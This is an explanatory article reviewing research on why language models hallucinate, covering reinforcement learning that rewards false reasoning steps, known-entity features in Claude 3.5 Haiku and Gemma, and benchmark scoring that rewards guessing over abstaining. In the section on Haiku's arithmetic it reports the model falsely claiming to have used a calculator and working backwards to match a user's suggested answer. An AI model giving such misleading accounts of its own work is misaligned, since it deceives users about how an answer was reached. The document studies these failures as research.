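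A = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Atmakuru and Goyal sampled eight rollouts per question. Suppose two are correct and earn a reward of 1, and six are wrong and earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training makes every token of the Everest rollout more probable, including the tokens that place Everest in Arizona, with a strength proportional to 1.73.

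Rewarding a whole rollout makes more sense in tasks that need several steps. If a model miscounts the letters in a word, notices and counts again, the reward reinforces a useful habit of checking. But Atmakuru and Goyal argue that recalling a fact doesn't require working through steps, so exploring wrong answers first has little benefit.

To measure the effect, they trained six open models from the Qwen and Olmo families on two sets of 3,609 questions. One set came from TriviaQA. The other came from QuALITY, the reading task that Wen and colleagues used. Here the models had to answer without the passages, which they had studied in an extra round of pretraining.

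For each question with both correct and wrong rollouts, Atmakuru and Goyal picked a correct rollout at random. GPT-4.1-mini extracted a false statement from that rollout's reasoning and checked it against the passage or the web. One of the researchers checked 200 of the TriviaQA statements by hand and found that 98% were false. In samples of correct rollouts, between 27% and 55% of the sentences in the reasoning contained a false statement, depending on the model and the question set.

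### What the models memorised

Each false statement h became a multiple-choice question with h and three other options. Recall, a(M, h), is 1 if model M picks the falsehood and 0 if it doesn't. The memorisation score is

m(h) = average of a(M, h) over the versions saved after the update − a(M, h) for the last version saved before it.

The update here is the training step that rewarded the rollout containing h. For each model, Atmakuru and Goyal saved the starting version and eight more during training. Suppose the Everest rollout earns its reward just after the third of those eight, which didn't pick Arizona. If three of the five later versions pick it, the score is 3/5 − 0 = 0.6.

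Across the six models and both question sets, the average score was 4.83 percentage points, compared with 0.17 for falsehoods from questions kept out of training. A general sharpening of probabilities should have affected both groups, since they came from the same models. Falsehoods from rollouts that ended in a wrong answer scored between about −3.0 and +1.2, so producing a falsehood during training was not enough for the model to memorise it. This suggests that the reward played a role.

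The 4.83-point increase is modest compared with the models' starting rates. Before the update, they already picked their own falsehoods 61% to 80% of the time on QuALITY and 35% to 48% on TriviaQA, where random choice would give 25%. Most of their tendency to pick these falsehoods therefore predated the reward. Over two passes of training, the models' accuracy on new questions also rose by an average of about 3 points on TriviaQA and 9 on QuALITY.

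Picking a falsehood from a list also doesn't show that a model will state it when no list is given, as Atmakuru and Goyal acknowledge. They therefore tracked the log-probability of each falsehood given its original question, a measure closer to ordinary writing. This log-probability rose sharply after the update and stayed higher, with no comparable rise for the controls. But a statement can become several times more probable and still almost never appear in an answer.

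Retracting a falsehood made no measurable difference. On TriviaQA, the only dataset where Atmakuru and Goyal tested this, the average score was about 3.8 for retracted statements and 3.9 for the others, and no model showed a statistically significant gap. The retraction labels were only about 90% accurate, so the test could have missed a small difference. But one would expect this result because the reward step reinforces the false statement along with its retraction.

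Memorisation was generally strongest on the hardest questions. The advantage formula may explain this, because it reinforces a correct rollout more strongly when fewer rollouts are correct. If seven of eight are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 0.38, but if only one is correct, its advantage is 2.65. The stronger reinforcement is useful when the one correct rollout used a good method, but much less so when it reached the right name after several false statements.

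Atmakuru and Goyal also replaced one option with "None of the above". The models chose it on about 29.5% of questions before the update and 22.3% after it, while the controls showed no consistent change. Choosing this option is a limited form of abstention, since the model rejects the listed answers without admitting ignorance. Still, the direction of the change matches what o3 did on PersonQA.

In a check of 200 TriviaQA items, 39 happened to include the true answer among the options. After one pass of training, the models chose the true answer in 15 of these items, down from 27, and the reinforced falsehood in 14, up from 8. The numbers are small, but they suggest that reinforcing a falsehood can displace a correct answer.

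A second pass of training did not erase the memorised falsehoods, and a different algorithm, PPO, gave similar scores. Adding a penalty for drifting from the starting model lowered the QuALITY score by only 0.52 points, though the penalty was weak (a coefficient of 0.001). A more direct remedy would be to check the reasoning as well as the answer. But checking every statement takes a lot of resources, and developers would have to decide how to treat falsehoods that the model later corrects. Penalising them might discourage the self-correction that helps with mathematics.

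### Do reasoning models hallucinate more?

None of this proves why o3 hallucinated more than o1. OpenAI says it trained these models with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought, but it does not say how much of that training used factual questions. Atmakuru and Goyal's mechanism requires training on such questions.

Researchers also disagree about whether the problem is general. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports growing evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more, but describes a dispute over models trained with both SFT and reinforcement learning.

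Li and Ng, in *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025), compared several groups of models with and without this kind of training, including DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They found much more hallucination, measured as untruthful answers or false judgements depending on the benchmark, on three benchmarks after large-scale reinforcement learning or training on long reasoning examples. They also examined 200 cases from one benchmark by hand and found that most of the errors came from incorrect reasoning steps.

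*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* reached a different conclusion by sorting models according to their training. It compared each reasoning model with a counterpart that doesn't reason first:

| Training for reasoning | Models | Change in SimpleQA accuracy (points) | Change in TriviaQA accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 4 | +0.6 to +4.7 | +2.2 to +4.0 |
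| Reinforcement learning only | 3 | −3.8 to +0.6 | −29.9 to −5.6 |
| SFT only | 5 | −5.0 to +0.1 | −16.0 to +1.7 |

DeepSeek-R1, which is in the top row, had a SimpleQA accuracy of 28.5%, against 23.8% for DeepSeek-V3. The two studies disagree about this pair of models, but they measured different things. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* treats lower accuracy as more hallucination, without separating abstentions from false answers. By that standard, o3 hallucinated less than o1 on PersonQA because it gave more correct answers, even though its share of false statements was twice as high.

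The evidence that complete training reduces hallucination is also weaker than it appears in the table. One of the four models in the top row, Qwen3-32B, was compared with itself, with reasoning switched on and off. Its gain shows that reasoning before an answer can help, but does not show the effect of the training. Hu and colleagues also cite work in which giving models more time to reason did not reliably improve factual accuracy.

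Some of the losses in the second row are failures to answer rather than false statements. When asked for a line from a television series, DeepMath-Zero, which had only reinforcement learning, kept repeating the same invented quotation and never gave an answer. Such repetition appeared in 14.7% of its wrong TriviaQA outputs, or nearly 10% of all questions, so it could account for up to half of the model's 20-point drop.

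The study also claims that models with incomplete training lose internal information about their own uncertainty. It tested this with a classifier that read the models' internal activity. But nine of the classifier's ten reported accuracy figures are identical to the models' own TriviaQA scores, which suggests a mistake in the table.

The SFT-only models offer an indirect check on Schulman's argument. Four of them learned by imitating the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that presumably has more facts to draw on. If imitating unfamiliar facts lowers scores, smaller students should lose more. This happened on TriviaQA, where the 8-billion-parameter student lost 16.0 points, the 14-billion one 5.7 and the 32-billion one 1.1, while the 70-billion one gained 1.1. The pattern didn't hold on SimpleQA, where the largest student lost the most (5.0 points) and the 14-billion one lost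 nothing. The students also came from different model families, and the study used released models instead of training its own, so it couldn't separate the effect of unfamiliar facts from other differences in training.

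## Claude 3.5 Haiku: recognising a name without knowing the facts

A model can learn to abstain on the right questions only if something inside it differs between facts it has learned and facts it hasn't. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports such a difference in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The difference seems to track mainly whether the model recognises a name, and a model can recognise a name without having learned the fact a user asks for.

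### How to trace a computation inside a model

In each of Haiku's layers, attention moves information between tokens, and neurons process the information at each token. Single neurons are hard to interpret because they usually take part in many unrelated computations. The researchers therefore trained a second network to reproduce the neurons' output from 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at a time. They interpreted features by reading the texts that activate them. For example, some features respond to Texas, and others activate before the name of a capital city.

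For a given prompt, the researchers calculate how strongly each active feature raises or lowers the others and the model's output. They draw the result as an attribution graph, with features as points and influences as lines, then remove the weak lines and group similar features by hand. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe the method in a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*.

The graph describes the second network, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. The researchers test it by changing the activity of chosen features in Haiku itself and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts. For example, Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with Austin. In the graph, Dallas features activate Texas features, which promote Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones instead, Haiku answered Sacramento.

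This intervention shows that the Texas features can determine the answer. It doesn't rule out other routes, and the same graph contains a direct link from Dallas to Austin.

### A refusal that is on by default

Lindsey and colleagues made up a person called Michael Batkin. When they gave Haiku the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without chat formatting, it behaved like a base model and completed the sentence with "pickleball". When they asked in a chat which sport he plays, Haiku apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him.

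In the graph for this reply, features that respond to the chat format in general activate a group of "can't answer" features. Since every chat has this format, Haiku apparently declines by default. The words of the name also activate features for unfamiliar names, which strengthen the "can't answer" features. Other features push towards naming a sport, but the reply is still an apology.

Michael Jordan's name, by contrast, activates features specific to him, which activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" group, which is active by default, so Haiku answers "Basketball".

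The mechanism fails when a name is familiar enough to suppress the default but the model lacks the fact. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. Karpathy's name activated several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features, though more weakly than Jordan's did. Once Haiku started to answer, it had to produce a title, and a famous paper from Karpathy's field was a plausible guess. Haiku declined when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study.

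This may help explain why models get references wrong even though few references appear only once in the training data. The data can include an author's name often enough for a model to recognise it, but list that author's papers too rarely for the model to learn them.

The researchers then switched the features on and off:

| Question | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Activate "known answer" features | Haiku names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
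| Jordan's sport | Suppress "known answer" features | Haiku sometimes gives words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Jordan's sport | Activate "unfamiliar name" features | No refusal |
| A paper by Batson | Activate "known answer" features | Haiku hallucinates |
| A paper by Karpathy | Suppress "known answer" features | Haiku eventually refuses |

The last row is the best evidence for the explanation of the Karpathy error, because the error goes away when the supposed cause is removed. The third row contradicts the simple version of the circuit. Most of the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' activity on the original prompts, which Lindsey and colleagues take as a sign that they have identified only part of the mechanism.

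The study covers only a handful of prompts about names, which were not chosen at random. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they present the successes. The second network reproduces Haiku imperfectly, and the researchers treat attention patterns as given. Haiku was also a small model for its time, and they expect that more advanced models may assess their own knowledge in more sophisticated ways. So the study shows that this kind of error can happen, but not how many of Haiku's hallucinations it accounts for.

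### The same signal in Gemma, before chat training

A few months earlier, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had found similar features in Llama 3.1 8B and the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal state into features. They had the Gemma base models complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

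Across all four entity types, some features were active almost only on known entities and others almost only on unknown ones. For example, one responded to the film *12 Angry Men* and another to the invented *20 Angry Men*. The features that best separated the two groups were in the middle layers.

The autoencoders learned these features from the base model, but the features also affected the chat model. On 100 questions about unknown entities, strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smaller Gemma chat model decline nearly every time. Altering its weights so that no layer could write to this feature made it decline much less often. Strengthening the "known" feature made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it normally declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma and in Llama.

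Ferrando and colleagues conclude that chat training reused a mechanism the model had learned in pretraining. The base model needs to distinguish familiar names anyway, because it can recall facts only about those. Strengthening the "unknown" feature also made later layers draw less information from the name, even when the name was familiar. Chat training would then only have to connect the existing signal to a new response, "I don't know". Haiku's two replies about Batkin fit this account, since only the chat format differed.

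### Does the model normally rely on this signal?

Ferrando and colleagues' interventions also added a change about twice the size of the model's whole internal state at that point. A change that large could trigger computations that ordinary questions never trigger. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested this on the smaller Gemma chat model. They first reproduced the original effect. On 400 questions about unknown entities, strengthening the "unknown" feature raised abstention from 33% to 79%.

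They then set the feature to a high value that it also reaches on ordinary inputs, but only at the last token of the name. Abstention rose by 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. When they set the feature above every value they had seen on ordinary inputs, abstention rose by 12 points.

In another test, they used matched pairs of questions about known and unknown entities. The model abstained 28 percentage points more often on the unknown ones. When they copied the "unknown" feature's value from the question about the unknown entity into the question about the known one, this reproduced only about 12% of the difference, again within the range of chance.

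Familiarity may still matter. Che and Li also tried a broader signal, the average difference between the model's internal states for known and unknown entities. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying this signal reproduced 89% of the difference in abstention, but removing it eliminated only 7%, perhaps because other parts of the model compensated. In Gemma, copying it reproduced 27% and removing it eliminated 61%. The signal that affects abstention therefore seems to involve more than a single feature. Che and Li also cite Vicentino's 2026 replication on a Qwen model, in which steering one feature didn't improve calibration but removing several increased hallucination.

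These results weaken the claim about Gemma's individual features more than the claim about Haiku, where Lindsey and colleagues changed groups of features. But nobody has published the same test with ordinary values on Haiku, and outsiders can't run it because Anthropic hasn't released the model's weights.

A model can also make up an answer about an entity that its internal state clearly marks as invented. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, a preprint from the company Alomana, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked the smaller Gemma chat model about invented entities, such as the capital of Norlandia. It made up answers to about 70% of these questions. Yet a simple classifier that read its internal state separated 50 invented entities from 50 real ones without a mistake. The direction in the internal state that marked an entity as invented had little in common with the direction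 that produced a refusal, and this was equally true of the base and chat models. Chat training may therefore have connected the two only weakly. Galeone and colleagues caution that the angle between two such directions doesn't predict how easily a behaviour can be steered.

Their perfect score may also be partly due to the names themselves. A measurement of the name's input representation, taken before any layer had processed it, identified the invented entities with 83% accuracy. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes the general problem that a classifier may appear to detect a model's knowledge of itself when it is only detecting cues in the question, such as the year, the topic or certain keywords. It recommends comparing every such classifier with one given only those cues.

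### Confident errors about familiar subjects

The Karpathy error suggests that a model's internal state may look much the same whether it recalls a fact or makes a guess about someone it recognises. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this on 12,293 factual prompts with LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B. In one of their examples, Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago", an association that leads a model to answer correctly when asked where he studied but wrongly when asked where he was born.

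To find such errors, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They called a wrong answer an associated hallucination if it depended on the name more than the average correct answer did. LLaMA gave 1,406 of these, along with 7,381 other wrong answers and 3,506 correct ones.

Classifiers that read the model's internal state distinguished the other errors from correct answers with AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.93. For associated hallucinations, the AUROCs were only 0.58 to 0.69, where 0.5 is chance. The probability of the answer didn't help, with an AUROC of 0.49. Associated hallucinations were bound to resemble correct answers somewhat, because the sorting selected errors that depend heavily on the name. But the classifiers could have used any other difference in the internal state, and they detected little.

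These numbers also suggest why training might produce a check for familiar names. Cheang and colleagues used Wikipedia page views to sort subjects into three levels of popularity. In the least popular group, 95% of LLaMA's answers were wrong, so declining to answer about obscure names would rarely lose a correct answer. In the most popular group, 48% were still wrong, and associated hallucinations made up about three in ten of those errors. A check on the name alone would let all of these errors through. It would probably let through several in a long answer about a partly known topic, because the model might guess at each further detail.

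Training LLaMA to decline was less effective for the same reason. After training on 1,000 associated hallucinations paired with refusals, it refused only 33% of new ones. After the same training on the other errors, it refused 82% of new errors of that type, but also 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

Other studies found somewhat more information about correctness. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73 on questions that Gemma didn't decline. The classifiers that Huang and colleagues trained on Mistral-7B's high-confidence answers also worked fairly well, perhaps because Huang and colleagues selected errors by confidence and so included both of Cheang and colleagues' types. Such scores can mix up the difficulty of a question with the correctness of an answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in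 Looped Language Models* (2026) separates the two. Early in the model's reasoning, internal states added little to predictions across different questions once the researcher accounted for difficulty. But they still helped to distinguish correct from wrong answers to the same question, which difficulty can't explain.

### How Haiku adds, and how it explains its adding

If a model has a partial signal of correctness that doesn't affect its answer, a user might try asking the model how it got there. Lindsey and colleagues did this with a sum. Haiku correctly answered that 36 + 59 is 95, and the attribution graph contains two parallel routes to that result. One estimates the sum as "near 92". The other handles only the last digits, with features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activating a feature for sums ending in 5. The two routes combine to give 95.

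When the researchers asked how it had done this, Haiku described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph shows no such procedure. Haiku learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, but it learned to add through whatever adjustments lowered its training loss. Nothing in that process forces its explanation to match its method, so the mismatch can arise without any intent to deceive.

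The same last-digit feature also operates outside arithmetic. Haiku completed a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* with the year 1995. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active because the year is the volume number added to 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced it with a feature for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The model can therefore calculate a date in a reference that it appears to have memorised.

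On harder problems, the explanation can be more seriously false. When asked for the cosine of 23423, which it can't compute directly, Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had none. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, although the method could have missed one. In another version, the user said they had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so Haiku worked backwards and gave the cosine as 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, Haiku's reasoning consistently ended at the new one, even though each written step looked like ordinary mathematics.

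A model's stated confidence can be just as disconnected from its internal state. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew an entity, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports that classifiers could detect from a model's internal states that it was computing with corrupted input, but its stated confidence reflected little more than whether the output looked plausible. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes Miao and Ungar's related finding that the internal direction that predicted accuracy was nearly perpendicular to the one behind stated confidence. They brought the model's stated confidence closer to the accuracy predicted by the first direction by intervening on its internal state.

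## SimpleQA: scoring that rewards guessing

Even if a model's internal state reliably showed which facts it had learned, training would still have to make the model abstain when it didn't know the answer. Most tests reward guessing instead, because they give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, makes guessing visible by counting abstentions separately from wrong answers. A second language model compares each answer with a reference answer and grades it correct, incorrect or not attempted.

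The 4,326 questions are short but hard. One asks for the years in which Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. According to *SimpleQA*, an online summary of the test, OpenAI had trainers browse the web for facts with a single indisputable answer that wouldn't change over time, and two trainers had to agree independently on each answer. A third trainer then answered a sample of 1,000 questions and matched the reference 94.4% of the time. After a manual review, about 3% of the test's questions appeared faulty. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, got fewer than 40% of the questions right without looking anything up.

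OpenAI's comparison of o4-mini with GPT-5-mini (which its post calls gpt-5-thinking-mini) used this test. Kalai and colleagues repeated it for their *Nature* paper, with somewhat different figures. They then ran it again with an instruction saying that only correct answers earn credit, so the model should always make its best guess:

| Model | Prompt | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
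| o4-mini | Question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When the prompt contains only the question, o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, although it makes nearly four times as many errors as GPT-5-mini. When both models have to guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate. Its lower accuracy in the first run therefore came from abstaining rather than from having less knowledge. The instruction to guess gave GPT-5-mini 5.8 more correct answers and 55.9 more wrong ones per 100 questions. If the instruction had no other effect, only about 9% of the guesses that replaced abstentions were correct.

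### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 out of 100 questions, and its guesses on the other 40 each have a 10% chance of being right. If it abstains on those 40, it scores 60% and makes no errors. If it guesses, it scores 64% on average, so it ranks higher on accuracy despite making about 36 errors.

Guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the chance of being right is above zero. In OpenAI's example, a model asked for someone's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point if it guesses and no chance if it says "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that if a test gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer.

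A penalty for errors changes this. If each error costs one point, the guesser's score falls to 64 − 36 = 28, while the abstainer still has 60. With a penalty of L points, a guess that has probability p of being right earns

p − (1 − p) · L

on average. This is more than the zero for abstaining only if p is above

t = L / (1 + L).

With a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, guessing is worthwhile only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. The threshold rises to 75% with a penalty of 3 and 90% with a penalty of 9. A test can create the same incentive without a penalty by giving t points for abstaining. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points and an error earns nothing, guessing is again worthwhile only above 75%.

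SimpleQA has a combined score, F1, that partly accounts for this. According to *SimpleQA Failure Analysis*, F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. In the example, the abstainer scores 0.75 and the guesser 0.64. GPT-5-mini also scores higher than o4-mini, at about 0.23 compared with 0.21.

But F1 only weakly discourages guessing by models that know little. One more guess raises F1 whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F1. For GPT-5-mini that threshold is about 12%, so even guesses that are wrong seven times out of eight would raise its F1. In any case, Kalai and colleagues note that people often quote SimpleQA accuracy alone, which the test's creators did not intend.

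### What the popular leaderboards reward

Kalai and colleagues examined four influential leaderboards in June 2025. HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard combine existing tests. The other two each rank models on a single test. SWE-bench consists of software problems, and Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert-level questions. The four leaderboards use ten tests in total, nine of which give essentially no credit for "I don't know".

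The tenth, WildBench, has language models rate replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user gets a 3 or 4, and a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations gets a 5 or 6. A model that honestly declines to answer may therefore score lower than one that invents an answer.

Some tests reward uncertainty, but they are less prominent. HELM's separate safety leaderboard includes a test of social bias. One question describes a Christian and a Muslim running from a bombing and asks who planted the bomb. The correct answer is that one can't tell. Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, which was above 70% for most models. Kalai and colleagues don't accept this as a measure of hallucination, because a model that always answers wrongly and always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero.

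OpenAI argues that more accurate models won't make the problem disappear. It says some models already get close to 100% on SimpleQA, but some real questions have no findable answer, however large the model or however well it searches, and an accuracy score still favours guessing on those.

More seriously, leaderboards may affect models less than the argument requires. Kalai and colleagues say that developers choose data, designs and training methods with scores in mind, which is plausible, but they don't measure the effect. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini, a more cautious model, even though it scored lower than o4-mini on SimpleQA accuracy, so a lower score doesn't always prevent a release. In its post, OpenAI also grants that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations.

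### Stating the rule in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose adding the scoring rule to the prompts of existing tests. They call a question "open rubric" if its prompt includes how the test scores errors and abstentions. For example, the prompt might state that a correct answer earns 1, an error earns 0 and an abstention earns 0.75. An ordinary question, whose prompt doesn't include the scoring rule, has a closed rubric.

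They tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models of the time, using a simple consistency check as an example of a method that reduces hallucination. The model answers the question twice, then compares its two answers. If they agree, it gives the first one, and otherwise it abstains. The table shows average scores per question without and with the check:

| Model | Rule hidden, no penalty | Rule hidden, penalty 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
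|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowers ordinary accuracy, shown in the first column, for every model. For Gemini 3 Pro, the first two columns imply that, per 100 questions, the check removed 10 correct answers and 19 of the 28 errors. Most users would probably prefer that result, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check. When the rule was stated, the check raised all four models' scores at every penalty tested, including 3 and 9.

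Part of this result follows from the design. The check stops hurting accuracy in the third column because, when the stated rule had no penalty, the researchers replaced the original check with one in which the model picks the better of its two answers and never abstains. The second column shows that a penalty is enough for the original check to improve the score, even if the model never sees the rule.

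Stating the rule also lets models adjust to it, so a developer doesn't have to choose between a model that tends to guess and one that tends to abstain. Without any check, GPT-5's score under a penalty of 1 rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when the prompt stated the penalty, and Grok 4's rose from 0.02 to 0.22. Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on about a third of the ordinary questions, but its accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46 when it was told to guess.

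Models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough at penalties of 3 and 9. Without the check, all four scored below zero at those penalties, so they would have done better to answer "I don't know" to every question. The check would also miss errors that a model repeats each time, like many of those that Huang and colleagues resampled.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that closed rubrics are closer to real use, because people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A model might learn to abstain when a prompt mentions a penalty but keep guessing when it doesn't. The right threshold also depends on the subject, since a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for a lift. Grading every answer as correct, wrong or abstaining also provides no category for a hedged answer such as "I would guess 1837".

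### Rewarding abstention during training

Developers can instead build the incentive into the reward, so that users don't have to state it. Outcome-based reinforcement learning usually rewards only correct answers, as accuracy scoring does. *TruthRL* (2025) reports that under this kind of reward, a model's share of abstentions quickly fell to nearly zero.

The alternative reward gives an abstention 0 and a false answer −1. GRPO compares each of a model's attempts with its other attempts at the same question. Suppose two of eight attempts abstain and six are wrong. Under the usual reward, all eight earn the same, so the model learns nothing from the question. Under the alternative, the average reward is −0.75, and the abstentions have an advantage of 1.73 against −0.58 for the wrong answers, so training makes "I don't know" more probable.

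Now suppose five attempts are correct and earn 1, two abstain and one is wrong. The average score is 0.5, so an abstention scores below average and becomes less probable. In the *TruthRL* training runs, the model likewise abstained less over time on questions where some of its attempts were correct, though it still abstained to a meaningful degree overall.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, used a milder incentive: 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer. Under this reward, a guess is worthwhile if it has more than a 10% chance of being right. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Xiaomi's MiMo-7B, on a mixture that included TriviaQA questions and mathematical problems, a quarter of which had no solution. These are the results when the reward ignored the models' reasoning,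 with the last column obtained by subtraction:

| Model | Test | Correct | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | TriviaQA | 33.7% → 41.2% | 65.9% → 18.8% | 0.4% → 40.0% |
| MiMo-7B | TriviaQA | 36.5% → 43.3% | 61.5% → 26.9% | 2.0% → 29.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | SimpleQA | 2.7% → 0.7% | 70.6% → 5.0% | 26.7% → 94.3% |
| MiMo-7B | SimpleQA | 1.9% → 1.9% | 51.1% → 12.4% | 47.0% → 85.7% |

On SimpleQA, Qwen3-4B avoided most errors by answering almost no questions. This was sensible under the reward, which favors answering only when the chance of being right is at least 10%. A model that can answer 3% of the questions correctly will rarely have that chance. But 88% of the few answers it gave were wrong, so a user couldn't assume an answer was reliable just because the model gave one.

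The results on TriviaQA are much better, with both models giving more correct answers and fewer wrong ones. Some of that gain may be specific to TriviaQA, which supplied part of the training data. MiMo-7B's errors fell steeply in the first 40 training steps, while most of the rise in accuracy came later. Wang and colleagues conclude that models learn to refuse much faster than they learn to answer correctly.

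The effect on other skills was mixed. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, MiMo-7B's score rose from 49.2% to 66.6%, but Qwen3-4B's fell from 62.5% to 55.0%. Wang and colleagues suspect that their training data were of lower quality than the data originally used to train Qwen3-4B.

All these rewards build in a single threshold for every user. A reward for calibrated confidence avoids this by having the model state a probability q along with its answer. One such rule subtracts (1 − q)² from the reward of 1 for a correct answer, and gives −q² for a wrong one. If the answer's true chance of being right is p, the average reward is

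p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²,

which is highest when q = p. An error stated with 95% confidence costs 0.90, while one stated with 10% confidence costs only 0.01. Users can then apply their own thresholds. The drawback is that the model still produces its guess, and as Kalai and colleagues point out, some users disregard low-confidence warnings.

### Which "hallucination rate"?

A model that declines most questions can look either excellent or poor, depending on what its errors are divided by. Kalai and colleagues' first run, without the instruction to guess, gives three very different pictures:

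| Wrong answers as a share of | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 77% | 21% |
| Questions attempted | 79% | 57% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 97% | 25% |

Wang and colleagues use all questions as the denominator. OpenAI apparently did too when it reported a 51% hallucination rate for o3 on SimpleQA, since *SimpleQA Failure Analysis* lists o3's accuracy as 49.4% and the two add up to about 100%. This rate measures how often a user will receive a false answer. How far to trust an answer the model has given depends instead on the share of attempted questions it gets wrong.

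The third denominator is less intuitive, but Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a widely quoted leaderboard from a company that compares AI models, uses it. Its hallucination rate is

wrong / (wrong + partly correct + not attempted).

The formula measures how often a model answers wrongly when it should have declined. A model that never declines has a rate of 100%, or slightly less if some answers are partly correct, even if it gets 95% of the questions right.

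A model can also look worse by this measure just because it has learned more. Suppose it answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines the other 30. Its rate is 10 wrong answers out of the 40 questions it didn't get right, or 25%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it used to decline, it has 80 correct and still 10 wrong, but its rate doubles to 10/20, or 50%.

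The opposite problem is that a model can get a very low rate by knowing very little. On an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, at 1%. As OpenAI's post explains, a small model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model that knows some has to judge whether it knows enough to answer.

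### AA-Omniscience and the scores of late 2026

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original test, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, drawn from academic and industry sources. Its main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Abstentions count as zero, so wrong answers carry the same penalty of 1 as in the earlier example, and the threshold is 50%. The score runs from −100 to 100, and zero means as many wrong answers as correct ones.

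When the test came out in November 2025, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models scored above zero and that Gemini 3 Pro led with 13 points. According to Artificial Analysis (2025), Anthropic's models did well because of their low hallucination rates, while OpenAI's and xAI's did so mainly because of their accuracy.

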